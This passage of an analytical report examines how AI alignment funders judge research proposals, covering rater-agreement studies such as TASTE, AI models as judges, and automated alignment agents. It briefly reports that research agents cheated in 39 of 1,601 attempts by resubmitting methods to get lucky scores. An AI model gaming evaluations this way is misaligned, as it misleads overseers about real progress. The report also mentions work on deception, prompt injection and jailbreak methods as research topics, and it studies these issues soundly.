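The separate scores may be more useful than the ranking. Controlling access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and came 44th. Respondents rated tractability for a budget of $10 million over two years, so a government with $500 million and ten years might reasonably put the same area near the top. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, longer programmes for this kind of security work.

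Their institute urged Congress and the National Science Foundation to fund the most promising areas. No funder appears to have said publicly that it used the ranking to choose grants. Coefficient Giving closed its $40 million call for proposals on 15 April 2025, shortly before the survey came out.

The areas that its staff favoured in that call overlap a good deal with the survey's ranking. Staff and respondents both favoured work on models that deceive their overseers and on practical uses of interpretability, and neither group favoured theory about why models generalise. This agreement is only weak evidence that either list is right, since both groups belong to the same small field. Debate, however, came under one of the staff's starred areas but ranked 32nd in the survey, where a tractability score of 3.5 lowered its rank. A funder could ask both groups what they think another $10 million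 for debate would achieve.

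## How far alignment researchers agree about proposals: the TASTE study

Coefficient Giving's staff and the survey's respondents broadly agreed about which areas matter, but researchers who agree on that can still disagree about which project to fund first. Baig and colleagues came closest to measuring this disagreement. They built TASTE to test AI models, which required a set of choices on which human researchers agreed. When two researchers independently compared the same two proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

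### What the raters did

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers through MATS and Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field, and they judged 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. It also wrote most of the questions, by working backwards from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. The proposals described experiments that two fellows could do in about four months.

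Four raters scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its research question and planned result, on its approach, and overall, and rated their confidence in each set of three scores as weak, medium or strong. A written rubric tied the overall scale to reference classes, much as the Mediating Assessments Protocol does. A 1 meant a typical AI-written idea, a 3 something a research trainee might suggest over lunch, and a 5 the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Raters could average the other two scores to get the overall score, or give more weight to one if it mattered more for the topic. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

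Every rater therefore had a rubric and ended with a holistic verdict, so the study can't show which works better. Its data could help, though. A researcher with access could average each rater's two component scores and check whether those averages agree more across raters than the overall scores do.

The raters had only 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. They then had an hour to discuss them, which added four minutes per proposal. The total of ten minutes is close to the nine minutes per application that recommenders have at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

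### Agreement before and after discussion

The four raters for each question formed two pairs. Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preferences with those of the two raters in the other pair, whom the rater had not talked to. They left out ties. The table shows how often the preferences matched, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Rater's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
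|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| Any | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

The headline result is that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but the 53% covers all comparisons, while the 68% covers only the one-fifth in which a rater felt strongly confident after discussion. Across all comparisons, agreement with researchers outside the discussion went from 53% to 49%, so talking to a colleague didn't, on the whole, bring raters closer to those researchers.

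Discussion may instead have made the label "strong" more informative. Raters have good reason to feel more sure when they learn that a colleague independently reached the same view, and less sure when they learn of an overlooked paper. If so, the label after discussion partly reflects a second opinion. A funder could still act on the confident judgments and investigate the rest, but about four comparisons in five would remain undecided.

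Even among confident judgments, the rise in agreement from 59% to 68% could be chance, because its margin of error is about 17 percentage points. Pairs of proposals written for different questions give a larger sample and a larger rise. When a strongly confident rater scored two such proposals at least two points apart, agreement was 59% before discussion and 79% after. But one researcher supplied most of the preferences after discussion, and the same few proposals appear in many of the pairs, so the pairs provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

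Confidence also varies from person to person. Three of the ten raters contributed nothing to the 68% figure because they had no strongly confident preferences that could be compared, while one other rater supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons. Two of those three had agreed with outsiders 58% and 60% of the time when working alone, better than most of their colleagues. A funder that listens to whoever sounds most certain may therefore be selecting mostly for temperament.

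### Discussion and averaging

A quicker way to use two raters is to average their scores without a meeting. Baig and colleagues tried this with the judgments that raters had felt strongly about before discussion. They averaged each rater's scores with the discussion partner's earlier scores and counted a preference if the averages differed by at least one point. Agreement with outsiders was 57%, no better than the 59% for a single rater. They conclude that discussion adds something that averaging doesn't.

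The comparison is weaker than it looks, because averaging two raters should hardly have helped here. If scores follow bell curves and two raters' scores correlate at ρ, the raters will put a random pair of proposals in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

Agreement of 59% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between raters. The average of two such raters' scores would correlate 0.35 with a third rater's, by the formula for combining two predictors, and agreement would rise to only 61%. Baig and colleagues had 44 comparisons for the averaged scores, far too few to detect a gain of two percentage points.

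The same formula converts the 53% for all judgments to a reliability of about 0.09, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and 0.25. Reviewers at the US National Science Foundation reach about 0.25. At 0.09, a funder would need to average the scores of ten independent raters per proposal to reach a reliability of 0.5. By the square-root rule, that average could correlate with a project's usefulness at up to 0.71, compared with 0.3 for one rater. However, few alignment funders could find ten qualified readers for every application.

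The study didn't try another version of averaging, in which a funder asks two people to score proposals separately and acts only where both clearly prefer the same one. If discussion mainly identifies the cases on which two people already agree, this method would find the same cases without an hour of meetings.

### How 135 proposals became 92 choices

A test for AI models needs right answers, and judgments barely more accurate than chance can't provide them, so Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases. If the raters shared the work evenly, each scored about 54 proposals, giving about 1,400 possible pairs per rater and 14,000 in total.

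The TASTE study first kept only pairs of proposals where one rater had felt strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The study then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The "correct" answer for each pair is that one rater's preference. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, and a second brought the total to 65.

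The 77% figure estimates how often other researchers would choose the same answers. In most pairs of proposals, the two came from different questions, and often no researcher outside the rater's discussion pair had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one outsider's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. This adds some noise, since a strict rater may have scored one proposal and a lenient rater the other, so they think the estimate is slightly low. In their summary of the work, they report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

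Agreement falls to about 70% if every pair that includes one of the four most common proposals is removed, which leaves 52 pairs. Dropping different pairs at the last step could have produced a figure anywhere from 70% to 82%. Baig and colleagues also used the same ratings to measure agreement and to check that their filters raised it, which tends to inflate the result slightly.

None of these numbers measures how often researchers agree on an ordinary choice between proposals. Nearly three-quarters of the overall scores were 2 or 3, so a typical choice is between proposals that one rater would score the same or one point apart. The 92 pairs exclude such choices, so the 77% agreement applies only to proposals that were easier to tell apart. Even among these clearer cases, on 16 of the 92 pairs most of the outside comparisons favoured the proposal that the answer key marks as worse.

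A funder's hardest decisions are about the proposals in the middle, near the funding bar. For those, 53% is a better guide than 77%.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, then used Anthropic's Fable 5 model to summarise them and sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The last column, an assessment of what might help, is not part of the study.

| Main cause | Share | What might remove it |
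|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% | Experiments |
| Different views of importance, tractability or novelty, or of how to weigh them | 21% | A fixed rule, in part |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | More time, or discussion |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | A literature search, or discussion |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
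| Doubt about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | A clearer instruction |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

Misreading, confusing text and unknown earlier work make up about a third of the total. These are the easiest to fix and have little to do with taste. A funder could let applicants correct factual errors in the reviews, as ARPA-E does by having its directors read applicants' replies. It could also have one person search for earlier work and send the results to all the reviewers before they score.

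The written rubric told raters to judge the ideas and not to worry about how well they answered the question, but how well they answered it was still one of the smaller causes of disagreement, accounting for 5% of disagreements.

The 21% matters most for the choice between rubrics and holistic judgment, but it combines two kinds of disagreement. If two researchers both rate a debate project 4 for importance and 2 for tractability, but only one wants to fund it, a fixed formula gives them the same total. If one rates its tractability 4 and the other 2, the formula gives them different totals. Baig and colleagues don't divide the 21% between these cases, so a formula would resolve at most about a fifth of the disagreements, and probably fewer. It would also resolve them by imposing a rule, so if the rule overrates novelty, researchers who accept it will agree on the wrong answer.

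Neither a formula nor more reading can remove the largest group of disagreements. Researchers who expect a technique to fail on larger models and colleagues who expect it to work may both have read the proposal correctly. This kind of disagreement is the most useful to uncover because it can often be turned into a testable question. Each researcher could write down the probability that the technique will still work on a model ten times the size. If a $6 million decision about debate depends on that probability, a $50,000 pilot is a sensible first grant. Scoring criteria separately tends to make such questions easier to spot than a holistic verdict does, especially if reviewers must state what they expect to happen.

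Together, the rows for misreading, earlier work, confusing text and fit to the question account for 37% of disagreements. If fixing these problems turned all of those disagreements into agreement, raters would agree on about 70% of comparisons instead of 53%. That estimate is optimistic, because some pairs who cleared up a misreading would still disagree about something else, and some raters may have agreed only because one of them misread.

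The percentages are approximate. Fable 5 had to give each disagreement one main cause, although many probably had several. People may also give reasons in a discussion that they came up with only after scoring, as Kahneman would warn. In one discussion that Baig and colleagues summarise, one researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step and the other objected that it wasn't novel. Their rankings stayed almost the same after the discussion.

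### Would other raters agree more?

The ten raters had at most four years in the field, whereas defenders of holistic judgment have senior researchers in mind. The rubric's top score was for work at the level of an experienced full-time researcher, which some of the raters had not reached themselves. They gave that score 20 times out of 1,071. They also judged some topics outside their own speciality, and Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match raters to narrower areas.

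Research team leaders may agree more, but evidence from other fields gives little reason to expect it. Experience made little difference to how well judges did in the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, and it explained little of the disagreement among Norwegian grant reviewers. Senior researchers with similar backgrounds might also agree more without being more accurate. Nobody has run the same study with team leaders, though twenty of them could repeat the first round in an afternoon.

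The proposals were also hard to agree on. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 80 for each question, and AI judges cut them to three, partly by favouring those most like the human-written originals. That probably removed the worst ones, on which researchers would have agreed easily. NIH reviewers also had trouble agreeing on applications that had all won funding. Each proposal was under 300 words, with no budget, preliminary results or named author. Grantmakers know who is applying, and a shared opinion of the applicant may account for much of their agreement.

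A separate attempt gave raters longer proposals, about 500 words each, but didn't have them discuss the proposals or say how confident they were. Half the comparisons were between AI-written proposals and reworded human ones, and neither kind won more than about half the time. Because raters agreed with each other only about half the time, the result would have looked the same whichever kind was better.

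In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, produced with a different method, in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the selectors. The selectors ranked one proposal last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals prove very little, but a middle ranking among human-written proposals is interesting for one that no researcher spent weeks writing. If reviewers with up to 30 minutes per proposal can't easily tell such work from a colleague's, funders should expect many more plausible applications without having more time to read them.

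### AI models as judges

If good judges are scarce, a funder might ask an AI model instead. Baig and colleagues asked 19 models to predict which proposal the rater had preferred in each of the 92 pairs. Fable 5 did best and predicted 60% correctly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%. The average score was 52%, and the lowest was 41%.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%, which is what Fable 5 scored. There is some evidence that its score was more than luck. It rose from 48% to 60% as the model used more reasoning effort, and it was 62% when the four most common proposals were excluded.

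The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. AI judges had already removed the proposals they liked least, so the remaining pairs differed less by a model's standards. This is restriction of range again, and it affects the models more than the people. The researchers behind the 77% figure had also discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model worked alone. Scores depended a good deal on the exact request. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict the rater's choice and 62% when asked for its own.

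#### Showing the models the rubric

Baig and colleagues also tested the 19 models with and without the raters' rubric. Fifteen did better with it, and the average rose from 47% to 52%. Fable 5 went from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, but Kimi K3 gained only one point and four models lost two to four points. Because the number of pairs was small, only the largest of these changes mean much individually.

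Adding examples of past judgments helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K3 scored 66% with both the examples and the rubric, the highest in that comparison. But the models' written explanations suggest that they often used the examples to learn what techniques a particular rater liked, which has little to do with recognising good research.

The models also didn't follow part of the rubric. Like the human raters, they were told to disregard how well a proposal answered the question. But on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, five leading models did 17 percentage points better, on average, when they couldn't see the question. Hiding the question worked better than telling the models to disregard it, so a funder that doesn't want an applicant's reputation to sway reviewers should probably remove the applicant's name.

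#### Separate criteria and overall verdicts

In another test, five models compared each pair separately on importance, tractability and novelty. Their overall preferences closely followed their importance scores, but those scores hardly predicted the human raters' choices. Their novelty scores predicted those choices much better, with a correlation of about 0.4, although the models gave novelty almost no weight in their overall preferences. If each score were a yes or no, a correlation of 0.4 would mean picking the raters' favourite about 70% of the time, well above the 60% that the best model achieved with its overall preferences.

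This resembles Dawes's example of doctors who recorded useful features of a biopsy but combined them badly. The result is only a hint, because novelty stood out after the researchers had compared all three criteria with the answers on the same 92 pairs. It also concerns agreement with a few raters, who had instructions to penalise already published ideas.

The raters tended to prefer the proposal that the models considered less tractable. That makes sense here, because the models scored tractability as the chance that a two-person team would complete the project, and the rubric said an idea needn't fit the four months exactly. Easier projects may also be less interesting. But a funder who defined tractability this way and added it to the total would move the ranking away from these researchers' preferences.

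#### Newer models and the missing answer key

The newer models in the test were not reliably better judges. Claude Opus 5, the newest of the 19, scored 51%, and all three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 48%. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't seem to make a model agree more with these raters.

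A model could score near chance for several reasons, and TASTE can't distinguish between them. The model could have worse taste than the raters, or better taste. It could have access to research published since February 2026, whereas raters had to judge the proposals as of that date. The test could also be too small to detect a modest skill. A model that correctly predicted that a favoured technique would fail would lose marks for it. In the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about facts, at least one researcher was mistaken, but it isn't known which one.

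Other tests of research taste use different substitutes for the truth. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) uses how quickly papers gather citations, which again measures the opinion of other researchers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results. Models and human experts designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and the test measured how much computing they needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human attempts and was about 2.3 times as efficient (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). So AI models can have excellent taste in experiments once someone has chosen the problem and defined success, but an alignment funder is paying for judgment about which problem to choose.

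## Research ideas judged first and tested afterwards

Machine learning researchers can sometimes check judgments of research ideas against experimental results, which the TASTE study could not do. They collect the judgments before anyone has results, then run the experiments. This works only for ideas whose success can be measured by a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models.

### Guessing which idea will work better

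In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two techniques for getting past a model's safety training. Each paper had tested both methods on at least three benchmarks, and the method that won on more of them counted as the better idea. An AI model summarised each method without its results. After students checked the summaries and corrected errors, 1,585 pairs were available for testing.

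Twenty-five language-processing researchers judged 45 of these pairs. Five of them with relevant experience considered each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%).

The experts shared some opinions, but those opinions didn't predict the results. On average, each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would average 69%, which is more than half because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The experts' 75% means that any two of them chose the same idea from a pair roughly 55% to 63% of the time.

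After seeing the results, Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate expert on each topic, and these experts together scored 60%. If five people guessed on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would score about 69%, so 60% is not evidence of skill. The sample is small, however, and the majority's true accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a search tool for older papers. This system scored 64.4% on the same 45 pairs. It got seven more pairs right than the experts did, a lead that could be luck. Its 77% accuracy on all 1,585 pairs could not be luck, but no experts judged the full set, and Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a hard subset.

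This is close to Meehl's comparison between clinicians and formulas. The trained system is in effect a formula fitted to past outcomes, though nobody can read its weights. Without that training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards, it picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with 61% for the far larger GPT-5. The researchers left out pairs with nearly equal results, so the task was easier than a typical choice.

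In both studies, models that had learned to write out their reasons before choosing did worse. Accuracy fell from 77% to 71% for the small model and to 48% for GPT-4.1. Having a record of thousands of earlier results seems to have helped more than being able to explain a choice, and alignment funders have no such record.

Published papers may also give a misleading picture, because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old one. A system could therefore score well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They also tested the system on 33 pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea with an existing method, and it was right in 21. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

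### How scores changed after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed 43 research ideas from proposal to result. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had proposed 19 of them and an AI model the other 24, and reviewers had already scored them from 1 to 10 on four criteria. Si and colleagues then assigned one idea at random to each of 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out and wrote a short paper. A second group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing which ideas came from humans and which from the AI model.

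| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every criterion. They were clearly ahead before the experiments and behind afterwards, although the final differences are small enough to be chance when each project counts once. A funder relying on the first scores would have favoured the AI ideas without any benefit.

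The average scores for the human ideas barely changed after testing, except for the overall score, but this doesn't show that reviewers could tell which ideas were good. Among the 19 human ideas, predicted effectiveness correlated only 0.02 with the effectiveness reviewers saw afterwards, and the overall scores from before and after testing correlated 0.16. For the AI ideas, these correlations were 0.17 and −0.09. With so few projects, only a correlation beyond about 0.4 could be distinguished from chance, so the scores may have had some predictive value that the study was too small to detect.

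The reviewers' comments suggest why the early scores were poor predictions. People reading a proposal often assumed that the method would work and scored the paper that would result. In a funder's terms, they were rating importance when they also needed to rate the chance of success. After the experiments were run, reviewers noticed missing comparisons with established methods, heavy computing requirements and results that didn't carry over to other settings. The first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these problems.

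A more specific rubric might have caught some of them. It could include questions about which existing methods the researchers will compare theirs with, what each experiment will cost, and whether the data exist. (One of the AI ideas depended on a dataset that didn't exist.) Nobody has yet tested whether such questions make the scores more accurate.

Disappointing results may also have lowered the novelty scores through a halo effect. The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty, although failing doesn't make an idea less original. But the second group may have known of more earlier work.

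A funder with hundreds of proposals might want an AI model to screen out badly designed experiments. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on this task, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals taken from papers that conference reviewers had scored for soundness. On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. Telling the models to be strict did not make them better at distinguishing sound proposals from unsound ones. They then approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones.

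### Testing many ideas instead of ranking them

If nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work, and experiments are cheap, researchers can test a large number of ideas and keep the best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this with AI agents. They chose ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and measured most of them with three to five benchmarks each. A method's score on a benchmark was

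share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would close half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that failed to improve the score on just one benchmark got zero overall.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Together they tested roughly 150 methods per failure. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea.

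On all seven failures, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea. However, the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. One round of testing might have fixed that. The best of 150 noisy measurements will also look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest between people and AI.

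Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' lead was much smaller against the best human proposal, which their best method beat by only 20%. Both methods used the same core technique, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. The agents' main advantage was probably that they could see their results.

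#### Why a few tests can beat an expert's ranking

Suppose there are 150 ideas, their quality follows a bell curve, and an expert's scores correlate 0.3 with quality. Such an expert would pick the better of two random ideas about 60% of the time. The best of the 150 will on average be 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the expert's favourite will be

0.3 × 2.65 ≈ 0.8

standard deviations above it. Someone who tests three ideas chosen at random and keeps the best can expect 0.85. Testing all 150 gives the full 2.65, if the test measures quality perfectly.

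A better judge, who picks the better of two ideas 77% of the time as the trained systems do, would choose an idea about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Researchers would have to test about 27 randomly chosen ideas to expect to find one that good.

Testing was also cheap in Chen's study. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the hardware for training. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

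Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two researchers who spent a week tuning four known methods had closed 23%. The paper draws the broader conclusion that the "sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of" research taste.

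Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that some of the agents' successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had ranked the directions first and funded only their favourites, they would have missed these results. In preliminary trials, agents also did much worse when they were given specific ideas written in advance, because many of those ideas sounded sensible but didn't work. Agents with only a vague direction could run a small test and change course. This is another reason to start with a small pilot grant and let researchers change their plans after the first results.

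The evidence is mixed on whether people still need to choose the starting points. Giving the nine agents different vague directions helped a lot, but in Chen's later study, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

#### When experiments are slow

Chen's agents could test 150 methods because each took half an hour to train. Carrying out all 135 TASTE proposals, each a four-month project for two people, would take 90 person-years, unless AI agents did most of the work. A funder has to choose among such projects before testing them, so even a modest ability to predict results is valuable. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast which long experiments are worth running. Such a model would need to learn from the results of many finished experiments.

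### What quick results leave out

Testing can replace expert judgment about which idea will score highest, but someone still has to decide what to measure. A web version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents that tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the text it was reading, with only one benchmark to improve. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second test of the same failure, and it made the model worse on a third.

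Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues ran simulated conversations designed to provoke deception and rated the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model averaged 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method to 5.7. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, so the agents' progress from the middle method to the top one may not have reduced deception at all. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only one other failure, where the top method did slightly better.

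A fixed list of checks can also miss side effects. The winning methods for all ten failures made models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check on general abilities let these methods through because it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

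Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A funder who pays only for ideas that agents can test would not fund research on them.

For the funder with $10 million, testing could replace much of the ranking of ideas within a direction. Researchers could try dozens of ways to train AI debaters and keep those that most often lead judges to answers already known to be correct. But these trials would only compare versions of debate. They wouldn't show whether the money would do more good in theoretical research, where a partial proof has no score to improve. The experiments in this section produced results within hours or months, but the value of a whole direction may take many years to become clear.

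Early citations give a faster measure, but they can favor a paper that ends up with fewer citations overall. TastyBench, a test of research taste, takes 38 papers on training models to reason and ranks them by how quickly other papers cited them over their first 15 months. The numbers are free and require no experts. Suppose one paper gets 10 citations a month for 15 months and then none, while another gets 2 a month for ten years. The first would rank far higher, even though it ends with 150 citations and the second with 240.

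Judging papers by how quickly they are cited also favours methods that other researchers can reuse immediately. The 38 papers came from a pool in which every paper already had at least 20 citations, so nobody could score well on the test by spotting good work that others had missed. A funder who trained a model to predict citation rates and followed its predictions would tend to put more money into already crowded directions.

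## What feedback alignment funders and labs receive

People mostly learn to choose well by seeing how their choices turn out, so the case for trusting senior researchers depends partly on which results they have been able to see. A researcher who trains a small model for half an hour can see the same afternoon whether an idea raised its score, but a funder who puts $6 million into debate research may never learn whether funding theory would have been better.

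### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein started from opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had spent decades studying its errors, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. In a joint article in 2009, they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular. Signs that people can observe are reliably related to what happens next.
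2. People have had the chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Poker players lose many hands they played correctly, but they can learn the odds over thousands of hands because the odds stay the same. Kahneman and Klein thought that share prices and long-range political events are too irregular for anyone to learn from, however much they practise.

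They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because a baseless intuition can feel as certain as a well-founded one. Skill is also often uneven. A professional may have excellent intuition for some parts of a job and none for others, without noticing the difference. An alignment researcher with excellent taste in experiments may feel just as sure when choosing between research directions, even without the skill to choose well.

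The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if its feedback is prompt, accurate and plentiful, and wicked if feedback is missing, late or misleading, so that people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. His best-known example is a doctor in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues to predict who would get typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor didn't wash his hands and carried the infection from one tongue to the next.

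A funder can mistake the effects of funding for evidence of a direction's merit. Money attracts researchers, who write papers and cite one another, so a well-funded direction looks productive partly because it has funding. A direction that every funder turned down produces very little, which seems to confirm that they were right to reject it.

### Four questions with different delays

A funder could ask four questions after making a grant. The delays below are rough estimates because nobody seems to have measured them across the field.

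| Question | Usual delay | Is the answer predictable? | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the experiment work? | Hours to months | Sometimes, for familiar kinds of experiment | The score may not measure the real aim |
| Did others build on it? | One to five years | Slightly | Fashionable work attracts more work |
| Did AI companies adopt it? | Months for a company's own methods, often years for outsiders' | Unclear | Cost and convenience matter as well as safety |
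| Did it reduce risk? | Many years, perhaps never | Unknown | Nobody can see the disasters that didn't happen |

Experiments come closest to a kind environment. Smith says Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to get a good signal on a new line of work within two weeks, which would allow about 25 attempts a year. But quick results don't guarantee skill. The language-processing researchers who guessed which of two methods had won on benchmarks did no better than chance, even though their field produces many benchmark results.

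A company can adopt a method very quickly when the researchers work there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic had already used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, has taken much longer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), which Irving co-wrote, still lists debate among methods with unsolved problems.

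Even after a long wait, funders might not learn what matters most, which is whether a grant reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and an excellent grant lowers it to 0.9%. The chance of getting through ten years safely rises from about 90% to 91%. About nine times out of ten, the funder would see ten safe years with or without the grant.

There are also too few directions to learn from. A funder would need to know the outcomes of about 85 directions to have an 80% chance of detecting that a criterion correlates 0.3 with success. O'Brien and colleagues divided the field into only 105 areas for their survey, and few of those have a settled result. By the time most do, AI systems may have changed so much that the lessons no longer apply.

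### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a research direction that senior researchers backed, tested and then partly gave up, and they wrote about each stage.

A neural network's internal activity at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Researchers hoped to work out what each neuron detects, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to pictures of both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for several concepts.

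A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that rewrites the list of numbers, x, as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training keeps the sum close to x while pushing most f values to zero, so only a few patterns are active at once. Ideally, each pattern then stands for one thing a person can name.

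If this had worked well, researchers could have read any internal activity in a model, and almost every other interpretability task would have become easier. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale the method to larger models and to study its basic science. Interpretability was growing fast at the time. Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

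#### What the researchers learned, and when

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had plenty of feedback. Researchers could score every new design on how closely its sum of patterns matched the original activity and how few patterns it needed, and the scores improved. But a perfect match was unrealistic, and nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and the rest of the team said they had learned little about whether their main hope was justified in the six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on the method. They got plenty of scores quickly, but the learning environment was still wicked because the scores didn't measure whether that hope was justified.

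The team then tried a task that is useful outside interpretability research. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on attempts to detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests in ways that were absent from the detector's training examples. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team compared it with detectors built from sparse-autoencoder patterns, because they expected detectors that used a few readable patterns to be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training examples.

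The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector that used one pattern couldn't fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 fitted them but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The linear probe got worse when the team replaced the original activity with the autoencoder's version of it, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information needed for the task. The patterns helped the team notice a flaw in its data, where harmful and harmless requests had different formatting, but the team might have found it with simpler methods too.

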